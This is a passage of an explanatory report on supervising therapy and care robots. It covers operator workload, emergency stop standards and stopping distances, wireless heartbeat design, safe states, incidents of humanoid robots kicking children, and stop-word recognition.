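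robots per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 20 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the formula gives 20 / 10 + 1 = 3 robots. The supervisor spends 10 seconds on each robot in turn and gets back to the first as its 20 seconds run out.

This only works if the robots need attention one at a time, and it leaves the supervisor with no spare time. But several children can be upset at once. Suppose each of the three needs attention a third of the time, at random moments and independently of the others. At any given moment, the chance that none of them needs it is 8 in 27, and the chance that exactly one does is 12 in 27. In the remaining 7 in 27, or 26% of the time, at least two children need the same therapist at once. With only two children, this happens 11% of the time.

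The real figure could well be higher, because a fire alarm or one child's crying can upset all three children in the room at once. The formula also assumes that a neglected robot only becomes less productive. A warehouse robot that waits an extra 20 seconds loses 20 seconds of work, but a frightened child who waits that long may become much harder to calm. And neglect time describes only the robot, which could run its script perfectly for 20 seconds while the child needed help after five.

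Fan-out is still useful as an upper limit. If the formula gives a maximum of one robot for a therapist, rearranging the screen will not let her manage three. A maximum of three means only that she could manage three when nothing unexpected happens.

### What operators say and do

For *Beyond the Session* (2023), Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues interviewed nine people who had used robots with neurodivergent children: six therapists, an educator and two people without clinical credentials. The interviewees had to divide their attention between a child and a screen, as a supervisor with a veto does, but they controlled what the robot said directly instead of reviewing its proposals.

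Two therapists said they had to be aware of "everything" in a session. A flickering light or a noise outside could absorb a child's attention. One therapist linked a boy's scratching to four days without a bowel movement. Cameras and microphones would have recorded the scratching but not the reason. A therapist who knows the reason can judge a proposal much better than the software can, if she has time to think about it.

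Operating the robot took some of that time. Interviewees had to monitor its battery and search through screens of buttons for the right reply while the conversation moved on. One described "a lot of scanning and searching" at the moments when a child was ready to learn something. Another said the biggest struggle was typing a new reply quickly enough. Elbeleidy and colleagues call this a trade-off, because the robot gives therapists more activities to offer but leaves them less attention for the child. The interviewees generally thought it worthwhile. But they had all chosen to work with robots, and the researchers found them through someone who builds such robots, so therapists who had tried one and given up were probably less likely to take part.

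They coped by preparing as much as possible before the session. One typed two whole books into the robot so that the child could choose between them. They also prepared lines to hide delays, such as "let me think about that", and one had the robot announce that it was sleepy just before its battery died. A supervised robot could use a short filler line in the same way, which would give the therapist a few more seconds to consider a proposal without leaving the child waiting in silence.

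In an earlier study, *Analyzing Teleoperation Interface Usage of Robots in Therapy for Children with Autism*, Elbeleidy, Rosen and colleagues (2021) used records from an American non-profit organisation to examine what its therapist had a robot say to two groups of autistic children aged six to nine. The prepared material contained 512 different lines, and the session logs contained 486. The researchers sorted them into building rapport, teaching the lesson, giving feedback, regaining attention and covering for the lack of a suitable answer.

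The therapist rarely used a line twice in a session, apart from feedback and some follow-up questions. This limits how much work a supervisor could save by approving a line once and letting the robot repeat it. Feedback such as "good job" would be easy to approve in advance, but it made up 15% of what the robot said, and most lines suited only one moment. The logs contain only the robot's words, so it's impossible to tell from them which lines came too late or upset a child.

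Mott's doctoral dissertation, *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* (2024), draws on the same interviews to explain how operators reduce social and emotional risk. They watch the child's mood, keep a wide range of prepared lines, write new ones when a conversation takes an unexpected turn, and cover for technical faults so that these do not hurt or confuse the child. To do this, operators need to be skilled with the controls as well as with children.

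Mott also reports group tests with five therapists who had never used a robot. One found the buttons "mass confusion". Another needed three attempts to share the code that connects two devices. When a colleague made a robot speak, one therapist answered it cheerfully, apparently without realising that a person was controlling it. If a therapist can make that mistake with the controls in front of him, a clinic shouldn't assume that new staff will know which of a robot's actions are its own. A catch rate measured with experienced operators would be a poor guide to how much someone would catch in their first week.

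For *Designing socially assistive robots for clinical practice*, Oliva, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) held a four-week online discussion with 13 speech-language pathologists, who treat speech and communication problems. Most had little or no experience of such robots, so their answers are about what they would accept, not what works. They wanted personal control, behaviour they could adapt to each child, and a robot they could easily reprogram or pause. Some worried that one very noticeable tool would make their sessions less flexible. Large caseloads are a main reason these clinicians want robots, but they also leave little time to learn to supervise one, and one clinician said that her department "can't even keep up with up-to-date technology".

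### Remote control in an elder-care clinic

Sobrepera, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into the deployment of a social robot-augmented telepresence robot*, tested remote control with older patients in Philadelphia. Their robot, Flo, has a small humanoid on a wheeled base with a video screen. A therapist in another room could talk to the patient on the screen, type lines for the humanoid to speak, change its face, move its arms and start exercise games. Two physical therapists and a therapy assistant used it with 11 patients in 23 sessions. The results mostly describe how the two physical therapists used the robot, because the assistant ran only one session.

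The therapists used the robot very differently. The first relied on its two built-in games, and the sessions averaged 13 minutes. The second therapist's sessions averaged 25 minutes, and the patient and the robot chatted for about half of that time. The therapist had to type every reply, which caused long pauses, but most patients accepted them when told that the robot was thinking. One day the therapist remembered only at the end of the session to make the robot's face look happy.

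The therapists' ratings of mental demand fell over successive days, but in the final survey the second therapist wrote that the robot made common clinical work harder because it needed "constant input to perform any functions". Both therapists found it harder to use than an ordinary video call. The first complained that the preset games, which saved the most effort, made it difficult to change a treatment plan during a session.

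Sobrepera and colleagues recommend predicting what the therapist wants the robot to say, making activities easier to change, and automating details such as the robot's face. The therapist would then type less but spend some of the time saved on checking. She would have to read the suggested replies to pick one, and if the first is nearly always suitable, she may stop reading the others.

### Designing the controls

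For each decision, the therapist's screen should show little more than what the robot is about to do, why, and how long she has to stop it. If the screen says "Clap and play music, because she seems bored", a therapist who can see that the child is frightened can spot the mistake at once. If it says only "clap", she has to work out the reason herself. A full log of sensor readings would take too long to read during the session, so it belongs in a separate view for afterwards. Elbeleidy and colleagues similarly recommend separate views for different parts of a session, with feedback always accessible.

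Therapists can do much of the approving before a session. A therapist who reads the script in advance can check every planned line without a countdown, and the archival study suggests leaving gaps in those lines for details such as a child's name. She can also forbid actions outright. Yan's results are a reason to be cautious about the third option, "ask me". If therapists choose it for most kinds of action, they postpone the decisions to the moment when they are busiest. It would be better to make them choose "allow" or "never" for whatever they can judge in advance, and keep "ask me" for actions that depend on the child's state.

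An alert should mean that the therapist needs to look now. Good reasons include the robot proposing to do something loud or new, signs of distress that the software can't interpret, and a weak connection. A low battery can wait for a pause in the session, unless the robot is about to shut down. A vibrating wristband could alert the therapist without alerting the child, though this is a design suggestion that these studies didn't test. Alerts also have to be rare, because if nine out of ten are trivial, the therapist will learn to ignore them all.

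A second person is necessary when one person would have to do two urgent things at once. If the child might run away, fall or need holding, the adult beside her can't also be the only one watching a three-second countdown. A patient whose therapist is operating the robot from another room also needs someone nearby. In the Philadelphia pilot, a member of the research team waited in an adjacent room or hallway. New operators need an experienced colleague for their first sessions, and so does anyone whose robot has just received new software. The two people should agree in advance who stops the robot, or each may leave it to the other.

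Clinics could measure their own catch rates by occasionally inserting a proposal that is obviously wrong and that the robot cannot carry out. Software tests airport security staff in a similar way by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images. If a therapist missed four out of ten test proposals, the clinic would know it needed a longer window, fewer proposals or another person. The tests would take some of the therapist's attention, so they should be few. The clinic should use them to judge the arrangement, not to punish the therapist. They would also make bad proposals less rare, which might help her notice the real ones.

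### Should therapists keep the controls?

The therapists in these studies mostly operated their robots themselves, and some researchers think this should remain normal. Mott argues that robots in children's therapy should stay at low levels of autonomy because mistakes matter a great deal, many people share responsibility for the treatment, and sessions are unpredictable. A robot that mistakes a child's fear for excitement could damage the trust that therapy depends on. Remote operation leaves such judgements to someone trained to make them. Elbeleidy and colleagues add that remote operation is cheaper, because a robot controlled by a therapist doesn't need sensors to interpret the child. The software discussed in their interviews can use an ordinary phone or tablet as the robot's face.

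Another argument for remote operation, which neither work emphasizes, is that an operator's lapse in attention usually causes a delay, while a supervisor's can let a bad action through. People who choose every action are also less likely to lose track of what the robot is doing.

Esteban and colleagues, however, considered remote operation unsustainable, partly because it required an additional trained person. That objection is weaker when the therapist leading the session also holds the tablet, as in the archival study. But operators who have to find or type every line still have less attention for the child and may miss the distress they are there to notice. Preparing more lines in advance helps during the session, but American therapists are often paid only for session hours, so this preparation may be unpaid.

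Remote operation also does little for people who get no therapy because there aren't enough therapists. Sobrepera and colleagues cite a study in which a robot that directed exercises on its own gave 11 stroke patients 306 sessions in five to seven weeks. Their own 11 patients had 23 sessions in under three weeks. The two studies had different aims, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but a clinic would struggle to provide hundreds of sessions if a therapist had to type the robot's half of each conversation.

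The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Hardly anyone wants to control every joint by hand. In *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*, Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova found very few examples of people remotely operating a full humanoid. Flo's therapists mostly started prerecorded movements. Supporters of remote operation also recommend suggested replies that wait for approval. Elbeleidy and colleagues accept automatic help with writing lines before a session, but insist that the therapist be able to override any of the robot's functions during it.

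Who should choose what the robot says or does next to the child is still disputed. For now, the case for leaving that choice to the therapist is stronger in open conversation about a child's feelings, because nobody can script it and a wrong reply can do real damage. The case is weaker for counting exercises or repeating a gesture, where the robot has few possible actions and a therapist can check them all beforehand. None of these studies compared how often therapists missed a child's distress when operating a robot and when supervising one. That comparison would do more to settle the dispute than another survey of therapists' preferences.

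## Remote stop controls

Whether a therapist chooses a robot's actions or only vetoes them, she also needs a way to stop a movement that has already started. If NAO is swinging its arm towards a child's face, rejecting its next proposal won't help. Robots often have several controls that people might call "stop":

| Control | What triggers it | What the robot does | How it starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
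| Pause | The operator taps a button in the software | Holds still with its motors on | The operator taps "resume" |
| Protective stop | A safety sensor detects a person too close, or a bumper touches something | Stops moving but keeps its place in the program | Sometimes by itself, once the way is clear |
| Emergency stop | A person presses a red button | Stops all dangerous movement and stays stopped | A person resets the button, then gives a separate start command |
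| Power-off | A person turns the robot off or takes out the battery | Loses everything, including its sensors | The robot boots from scratch |

An operator can pause the robot when a child needs a minute to calm down. The pause relies on the robot's ordinary software, so it may fail if that software malfunctions. The emergency stop is for movement that could injure someone, and power-off is for electrical dangers such as a spilled drink. Some robots also stop at a spoken word, but that command still has to reach the motors.

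### What the technical standards require

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the motors' power. Its 2016 edition, amended in 2021, has three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once.
- Category 1 uses the motors to slow the machine down, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 uses the motors to slow the machine down and leaves the power on.

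Suppose a robot arm is holding a cup of hot tea above a patient in bed. A category 0 stop engages the brakes abruptly, which may spill the tea. If the arm has no brakes, it falls. With category 1, the arm slows over perhaps half a second, the brakes close, and then the power goes off. With category 2, the motors hold the cup steady, but a fault in the motor control could still move the arm.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, both of which cut power to the motors, either immediately or once the machine has stopped. This works well for a machine on a solid base, but a two-legged humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance. It will fall after either kind of stop unless it sits or kneels before the power is cut.

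The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to take priority over everything else the machine is doing, but the stop must not disable anything that could free a trapped person. One action must be enough to trigger it. The button stays in until somebody releases it by hand, and releasing it must not restart the machine. People also need to know which machines a button stops, especially in a room with two robots. The standard allows the emergency stop only as a backup to barriers, distance and safe design.

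Radio controls can fail without anyone noticing, so IEC 62745 (2017) adds requirements for machines with wireless controls. The machine must stop automatically if it loses contact for longer than a set time. It must respond only to its own controller and must not start moving again just because the signal has returned. ISO 13850 also requires at least one emergency stop on the machine itself when the others are wireless. There must also be a way to tell whether a button is working, such as a light that is on only while the handset is connected.

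Standards bodies replace these documents periodically, so a clinic should ask which edition a maker tested against. The standards are written for machinery, so a small therapy robot may have been designed to other rules, or to none that cover stopping. Legal requirements for stops are a separate question.

### From the button to the motor

In a well-designed wireless emergency stop, the signal takes a short route:

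1. The button forces two electrical contacts apart. There are two in case one sticks.
2. The handset sends a stop message several times. Each message includes the handset's address, a counter and a checksum, so the receiver can ignore other handsets and detect old or damaged messages.
3. A receiver in the robot opens two separate circuits.
4. A safety controller, which does nothing else, detects that either circuit has opened and signals the motor drives.
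5. The drives cut the current that turns the motors, either immediately or after a short braking period. A timer cuts it anyway if the braking fails.
6. Springs close the brakes, if the robot has any, as soon as the current that was holding them open stops.

Losing power or contact at any step has the same effect as pressing the button, so a broken wire or a flat battery stops the robot.

A tap on a stop button in a tablet app usually goes through the app, the tablet's operating system, the clinic's Wi-Fi, the robot's operating system and the program that selects the robot's actions before it gets to the motors. If that program is stuck in a loop, it may never read the message, and if it has a bug that makes it ignore new instructions, it will ignore the stop too. An emergency stop must therefore not pass through the software it is meant to stop. A separate route also prevents updates to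 the robot's behaviour from accidentally disabling the stop.

Makers of large humanoids want their safety systems to have more information about what the robot is doing. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in July 2026, Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. Nvidia's system interprets sensor data about possible hazards and lets the robot keep working when conditions are safe, which could prevent many unnecessary stops. This need not weaken the emergency stop, provided the functional software can request a stop but can't cancel one. The red button should still bypass both systems, because the software can misinterpret a scene.

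### How far the robot travels before it stops

A robot keeps moving while somebody reacts, while the signal travels and while the brakes work:

stopping distance = speed × total delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A wheeled robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, a slow walk, could travel 0.725 metres between the moment a problem appears and the moment a remote stop halts it. If an attentive person takes 0.8 seconds to see the problem and press the button, the radio link takes 0.2 seconds, and the controller and brakes take another 0.2, the total delay is 1.2 seconds. The robot travels 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 metres in that time. If it then slows by 1 metre per second every second, it travels another 0.5² / 2 = 0.125 metres while braking.

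Most of that distance comes from the delay. Brakes twice as strong would save about 6 centimetres, while halving the delay would save 30. The next table shows the distance for three delays: 0.4 seconds if a sensor triggers the stop, 1.2 seconds for someone watching with a finger on the button, and 5 seconds for someone who has to turn round and work out what is happening, which is realistic for a busy therapist.

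| Speed | Sensor (0.4 s) | Watching (1.2 s) | Busy (5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.33 m | 1.28 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.33 m | 0.73 m | 2.63 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.90 m | 1.70 m | 5.50 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.80 m | 4.40 m | 12.00 m |

The bottom row is plausible. In *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) expect robots that move among pedestrians to travel at up to 2 metres per second and weigh between 20 and 250 kilograms.

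The formula leaves out the robot's reach and the child's movement, both of which matter with children. If the robot's arm extends half a metre in front of its wheels, the clear space has to be half a metre longer. In the example, the robot takes 1.7 seconds to stop, and a child who runs towards it at 2 metres per second covers 3.4 metres in that time.

A stop button is nearly useless against a fast limb. A humanoid's foot moving at 5 metres per second covers a metre in 0.2 seconds, before anyone could react. Operators can only protect nearby children in advance, by keeping them out of reach, putting up a barrier or not allowing the robot to kick.

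### The heartbeat and false stops

A remote control that has lost its connection can't send a stop message. Engineers therefore program the remote to keep sending a signal, called a heartbeat, and the robot to stop when the heartbeat doesn't arrive. They have to decide how many heartbeats in a row the robot must miss before it stops.

Suppose the remote stop control sends ten messages a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1% are lost, each independently of the others. The chance that two given consecutive messages are both lost is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A robot that stops after two consecutive losses would therefore stop needlessly about 3.6 times an hour, which is more than once per 20-minute session on average. If it waits for three, the rate falls to about 0.036 an hour, or one false stop every 28 hours. This reduction seems well worth the extra tenth of a second before the robot stops,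 during which a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres.

Real losses come in bursts. When someone stands between the handset and the robot, or the clinic's Wi-Fi gets busy, several messages in a row disappear. The last column of the table below also assumes a 1% loss overall, but with a 50% chance that each lost message is followed by another.

| Misses before the robot stops | Time without contact | False stops per hour, independent losses | False stops per hour, losses in bursts |
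|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 360 | 180 |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 3.6 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.036 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.5 s | almost none | 11 |
| 10 | 1 s | almost none | 0.35 |

With bursts like these, going from two misses to three only halves the false stops. To get down to one every three hours, the robot would have to tolerate a full second of silence, during which it could travel half a metre. A second radio on another frequency would probably help more than waiting longer. The robot could also slow down after two misses and stop after five, so that a brief interruption doesn't look like a breakdown. To choose the limit, engineers need to measure losses in the room itself, with people moving around.

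False stops are dangerous as well as annoying, because staff who are tired of them may raise the limit or switch the function off.

The heartbeat should also carry the state of the stop button. If one program on a tablet sends the heartbeat and another displays the button, the display can freeze while the heartbeat continues. The robot would then keep moving even if the therapist tapped the button. A heartbeat also doesn't prove that anyone is watching, because a handset lying on a shelf sends it just as regularly as one in a therapist's hand.

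### When stopping does harm

Large humanoids are the clearest case of robots that can become more dangerous when their power is cut. Some now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warned in the Journal's report that one that loses power "can fall over and crush you". By a rough calculation, an 80-kilogram robot rolling at 0.5 metres per second has about 10 joules of kinetic energy. If the same robot topples and its centre of mass drops 0.9 metres, the fall releases about 700 joules, so cutting its power to prevent a gentle bump could do far more harm than the bump itself.

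Stopping a robot that lifts people can itself cause harm. If the motors lose power, the robot may drop the patient. If the brakes lock while a patient's arm is squeezed against the bed rail, the arm stays trapped. Staff then need a way to release the brakes by hand and have to know where it is.

One safety response can also set off another. Salvini and colleagues imagine a humanoid that follows a wheelchair user through an airport with the luggage. A passer-by bumps into the robot, which throws its arms forward to regain its balance and hits someone. The arm recoils, as it should, but this topples the robot towards the wheelchair, which jerks out of the way and rolls over an elderly person's foot. Each machine works as intended, yet someone is seriously injured. A safety test of either machine alone would not have revealed the problem.

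An emergency stop may frighten a child in therapy. If NAO suddenly goes limp in the middle of a game, it could look injured or dead, and a loud motor brake can add to the fright. This is a reason to use the emergency stop only for physical danger. When a child is merely upset, the neutral behaviour that DREAM's engineers planned is gentler.

### Dancers and a red button

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare detailed account of people using emergency stops at close quarters. Professional dancers, some of them disabled, improvised with two robot arms in a series of three-day workshops. One dancer moved the first arm by hand, and the second arm copied it next to another dancer. Each arm had its own red stop button and a team member whose only job was to hold the button and watch.

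An arm also locked by itself, without warning, when a dancer moved it too fast or too far, and this ended the dance. The dancers tried wiggling the arm to feel where the limit was, as they might with a human partner, but never found a reliable way to predict the freeze and had to move more slowly. Benford and colleagues suggest "soft boundaries," in which the arm would become stiffer or give some other cue as it approached its limit. A therapy robot could similarly slow down before it stops, so that the child sees the stop coming.

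In another session, a dancer turned her back on a moving arm and its gripper brushed against her. The button-holder tensed, her hand over the button, but didn't press it because she thought, correctly, that the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. With a child, though, a supervisor should not have to judge whether a collision is intentional, so the rule needs to be that she presses the button immediately and apologises afterwards if the stop was unnecessary.

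The one real emergency happened during a test, when somebody mistakenly played one robot arm's recording on the other. A dancer was leaning back on cushions nearby with their prostheses off, not expecting to dance. Twelve seconds into the video, the button-holder shifted her gaze to follow the robot arm as it went lower. At 20 seconds, the dancer drew in their arms and the software operator stood up. At 27 seconds, the robot arm turned quickly towards the dancer's legs. At 29 seconds, as it came close to the dancer's thigh, the button-holder pressed the button and the robot arm stopped with a loud clunk.

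The button-holder had no other job and her hand was already over the button, but she still took about two seconds to press it after the arm changed direction. The 1.2 seconds in the earlier calculation is therefore optimistic. People grew uneasy for about ten seconds, but nobody spoke. Afterwards, the button-holder wasn't sure she had pressed the button properly, and Benford and colleagues conclude that people need to practise. The soft furniture the team had added for safety may have made it harder for the dancer to get away. The button stopped only one arm, so the other kept moving throughout.

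The study covers a few skilled adults and one emergency, so it can't show how often the person holding the stop button hesitates. It does reveal problems that a test of the button alone would miss.

### Safe states

A safe state is the condition a robot should reach after a stop so that the stop itself harms nobody. It depends on the robot and on what the robot is doing at the time. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes this point about factory robots: a physical action is not all-or-nothing, and stopping halfway through can create risks of its own. Engineers should therefore decide in advance how the robot is to leave each action. A few examples for care and therapy:

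| Robot | Worst moment to cut the power | Possible safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Small humanoid on a table | While standing near the edge | Crouches, then relaxes its motors |
| Wheeled robot | On a ramp | Stands still with its brakes on |
| Two-legged, adult-sized humanoid | Whenever it is on its feet | Kneels or folds up, then cuts the power |
| Feeding arm | With the spoon in someone's mouth | Backs out slowly the way it came in |
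| Patient lift | With the patient in the air | Holds still, then lowers the patient under manual control |

Each of these design suggestions needs testing on the robot concerned. They assume that the motors and their controller still work. If those have failed, the robot can only cut the power, so it should spend as little time as possible in positions where cutting it would hurt someone.

Pepper, a humanoid robot, can have a simple stop control because it moves on a wheeled base and doesn't have to balance on two feet. According to *PEPPER*, an instruction page from its maker, Aldebaran, pressing the stop button through the robot's soft cover halts it immediately. Aldebaran reserves the button for emergencies such as a liquid spill, a fall or unexpected behaviour, because Pepper doesn't save its data when stopped this way. The button is on the robot, so a therapist in another room can't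 use it, and one beside the robot has to reach towards it when she wants to get away. The instructions also don't cover what Pepper's arms and upper body do when the power goes. A clinic should find this out before a child leans on them.

Makers of adult-sized humanoids deal with the risk of falling in different ways. Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 176-pound (80-kilogram) model tries to recover its balance if a knee joint stops responding, and collapses straight down if it can't. This should protect people a metre away, though probably not a toddler holding the robot's leg. The American company Dexmate replaces the legs with a wheeled base, which holds the battery and electronics so that the robot won't tip over. Agility, another American company, has humanoids working inside a plexiglass cage in a car-parts factory. A wheeled base looks like the most sensible of these options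 for a hospital or nursing home, where floors are flat and people can't jump aside.

### Humanoids that kicked children

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot kicked a boy of about six in the abdomen during a martial arts show at an amusement park in the Urumqi Botanical Garden, in Xinjiang. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that he bent over in pain but was not seriously injured, and that his parents went to the police. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026), which draws on enquiries by the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily, identifies the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot had been punching, kicking and moving forward in front of a crowd of children, and the boy didn't get out of the way in time. A parent says in the Sing Tao article that staff did not react at all.

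According to Taiwan's Liberty Times, the park's manager was operating the robot, with no cordon and nobody keeping the crowd back. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* calls the robot "likely" a G1 and says that nobody has established exactly why it kicked the boy.

Reports also disagree about what the robot did next. Sing Tao Headline says that it stopped at once and backed away, whereas Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* says that it stumbled, regained its balance and continued its routine. If Mint's account is right, the robot kept performing near a child who was doubled up in pain, and somebody should have pressed a stop button then. A button could hardly have prevented the kick, since a spinning kick is too fast to interrupt, but a few metres of empty floor would have kept it from reaching the child.

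In an earlier case, on 12 November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while she was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, with her kindergarten class. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. According to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*, an employee was controlling the robot remotely, and the museum said he misjudged the safe distance and operated it wrongly.

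Yangtse Evening Post's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) reports that the museum said the robot was still in training and rehearsal. That makes it harder to understand why a class of small children was standing around it. The girl's mother said there was no barrier or attendant, and that nobody had given the family the operator's qualifications, training records or the robot's logs. The operating company settled with the family in August 2026, according to Yangcheng Evening News, and the museum still puts on robot shows.

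Human operators controlled both robots, but this didn't help because the children were already within reach. China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) found that shows have no common rules, so barriers, viewing distances and how quickly an operator can trigger an emergency stop often depend on the experience of whoever is on duty. An amusement-park manager told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can go into the business. His own park uses an operator and a separate safety officer for every show, forbids large, fast movements when the robot is interacting with children, and clears the crowd before any big movement.

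An expert panel at ISO is working on a standard for humanoids that might lose their balance, and expects to publish it by mid-2028. The ISO project that fits this description, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots, so it may not help much in a park or a therapy room. Neither child was hurt by a falling robot, and operators can already put up barriers to prevent another kick.

### DREAM's safety rules

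DREAM's *D7.1 Robot Ethics Manual* (2015), written before the project's trials began, requires an adult with safety training at every session and forbids leaving a child alone with the robot. It recommends keeping 60 centimetres clear on all sides of NAO, following the maker's guidelines. NAO is a little under 60 centimetres tall, so this is roughly as far as it can reach if it falls.

The manual allows a child to come closer, and even touch the robot, under adult supervision. DREAM's therapy depended on this exception because the child sat about 30 centimetres from NAO in the imitation sessions. The child's main protections were therefore the supervising adult and the robot's small size. The clear area remained the default for everyone else. A 60-centimetre clear area would be too small for an adult-sized humanoid that falls over, or for the wheeled robot in the stopping-distance example,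 which needs 72.5 centimetres even with an attentive operator.

Several other rules deal with falls and electricity. If NAO stands on a table, the table needs safety barriers. The floor should be flat, hard and smooth. Nobody should bring drinks into the room or use a robot with a damaged casing. The manual warns that a child could easily knock NAO over or be hit if it falls, and relies on the adults to prevent both. It also recommends letting a distressed child leave. The plan included about ten minutes of play with the robot before the exercises so that the child could get used to it.

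The manual requires one procedure for shutting the robot down in an emergency and another for emergencies involving the child, but it leaves the steps to the staff. For a small robot, one adult could press the stop while the other moves the child away. Once the robot is still, an adult can lift it by the torso with both hands, as the maker advises, and take it out of sight. Somebody should then tell the child what happened in a few plain words, such as "The robot is resting now." The staff should not resume the session with the robot until they know why they had to stop it.

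The manual was careful but partly out of date, because it included a commitment to follow the 1988 European directive on toys and the 1973 directive on electrical equipment, both of which the European Union had already replaced by 2015.

### Testing the stop before a session

The tests below take a few minutes and should be finished before the child or patient enters the room. A two-legged robot needs a mat or a harness because it may fall during the test. If a maker reserves a button for emergencies, as Aldebaran does with Pepper's, staff should ask how to test it safely.

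1. Check the robot's casing, its battery and the handset's battery. Make sure the floor is dry and the way out is clear.
2. Mark the clear area. For a robot that travels, use the stopping distance plus the length of its reach.
3. Agree who will press the stop and who will look after the child.
4. Run the robot at the highest speed the session allows, press the remote stop and measure how far it travels. If it goes further than last time, find out why.
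5. Press the stop again at a random point in an action, such as when an arm is raised. Gill-Lakhowal recommends random timing and comparing the result with the planned safe state.
6. Release the button. The robot must stay still until somebody gives a separate start command.
7. Switch off the handset while the robot is moving. It must stop within the set time, and must not move when the handset comes back on.
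8. Close the program that chooses the robot's actions, leave the motors on and press the stop. If it no longer works, it isn't an emergency stop.
9. Try the button on the robot itself. If there are two robots, check which one each button stops.
10. Have every adult who may need the button press it once, from where they will be sitting.
11. Write down the results. If any test fails, hold the session without the robot.

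## Stop words, code words and signs of refusal

Words and behaviour give people a way to stop a robot when they cannot reach a stop button. A therapist who is holding a struggling child may not have a free hand, and the child usually has no button at all.

A stop word, or safe word, is a word such as "pineapple" that everyone agrees on beforehand. When somebody says it, the robot halts or the session ends. A code word is a private signal from the operator to the robot. If the therapist says "What a sunny day", for example, the robot might drop the imitation game and start a calmer one, while the child hears only small talk. Many children also refuse without words, by turning away, crying or going quiet.

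A robot should obey a stop word from anyone in the room, since an unnecessary pause usually does little harm. It should accept a code word only from the operator, because otherwise a child who works out the code can steer the robot. A wordless refusal has no agreed meaning, so an adult has to interpret it.

DREAM's *Ethics white book for child-robot interaction for children with ASD* (2016), a draft for discussion within the project, recommended a safe word so that the therapist could stop the robot's actions from a distance, but did not propose one for the child. The recommendations in DREAM's final *Ethics white book* (2017) no longer mention a safe word. It would have been hard to introduce, because the clinical sessions took place in Romania and the project's speech recognition handled only English. Neither version reports a test of a safe word, so studies of how well software recognises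 other words have to serve as a guide.

### How a robot listens for one word

Engineers call this task keyword spotting. It usually works like this:

1. A microphone records the sound, and software cuts it into short overlapping slices, for example 20 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds.
2. The software describes each slice with a set of numbers called features, such as how much energy the sound has at low, middle and high pitches.
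3. A neural network trained on recorded speech compares the latest features with the sound of the stop word and produces a score, say between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the software sends the stop command.

Another method, used in *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021), is to transcribe everything people say and search the text for the word. This makes it easy to change the word, but the software has to recognise a whole sentence to find one word in it.

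Either method can miss the word or raise a false alarm when nobody has said it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. These invented figures show the trade-off:

| Threshold | Stop words missed | False alarms per hour | False alarms in a 45-minute session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 4 | 3 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| High | 50% | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At the medium setting, a therapist would see a false alarm in roughly one session in three. That seems tolerable if the robot only pauses and asks whether to go on. If there were three false alarms in every session, staff would probably switch the function off.

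Software that does well in published tests may have the wrong balance for a stop word. *I see what you hear* (2022) uses a common scoring formula, which for a single word is:

score = 1 − (chance of a miss + 999.9 × chance of a false alarm in any one second)

A perfect system scores 1, and a system that never detects anything scores 0. One false alarm an hour, or a chance of 1 in 3,600 each second, lowers the score by about 0.28, as much as missing 28% of the words. That penalty makes sense for searching recordings, but in therapy a false alarm wastes a few seconds, whereas a missed stop word can leave a frightened child with a robot that carries on. A therapy robot should therefore have a lower detection threshold than the one that maximises this score.

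Designers can also reduce false alarms without missing many more words. In *To Wake-up or Not to Wake-up*, Saidutta, Srinivasa and colleagues (2023) had the software check in stages whether a sound was speech, whether it resembled a keyword, and which keyword it was. This cut false alarms by up to a factor of eight. At best, the 0.375 false alarms per session would fall to about 0.05, or one every 21 sessions.

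### Why repeating the word may not help

If a robot misses a child's stop word once, it will probably be more likely to miss it again when the child repeats it, because the child's voice is the same each time. For a robot that misses a stop word 30% of the time, the chance of two misses in a row would be 9% (0.3 × 0.3), and of three 2.7%, only if each miss were independent.

Suppose one child in five has unclear speech, and the robot misses the stop word 90% of the time with these children and 15% of the time with the others. The average miss rate is still 30%. But after three tries, the robot has missed all three with about 15% of children, instead of the 2.7% expected if the rate were 30% for every child. Among the children with unclear speech, it has missed all three with 73%. These children may also need the stop word most, and distress is likely to make their speech less clear. The average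 miss rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the word will work for a particular child.

### Children's speech

Children's speech is harder for software to recognise than adults' speech because children's voices are higher, their pronunciation varies more and most training data comes from adults. DREAM's *Self-monitoring sub-system* (2019) relied on a 2017 study by Kennedy and colleagues when it criticised speech recognition for children.

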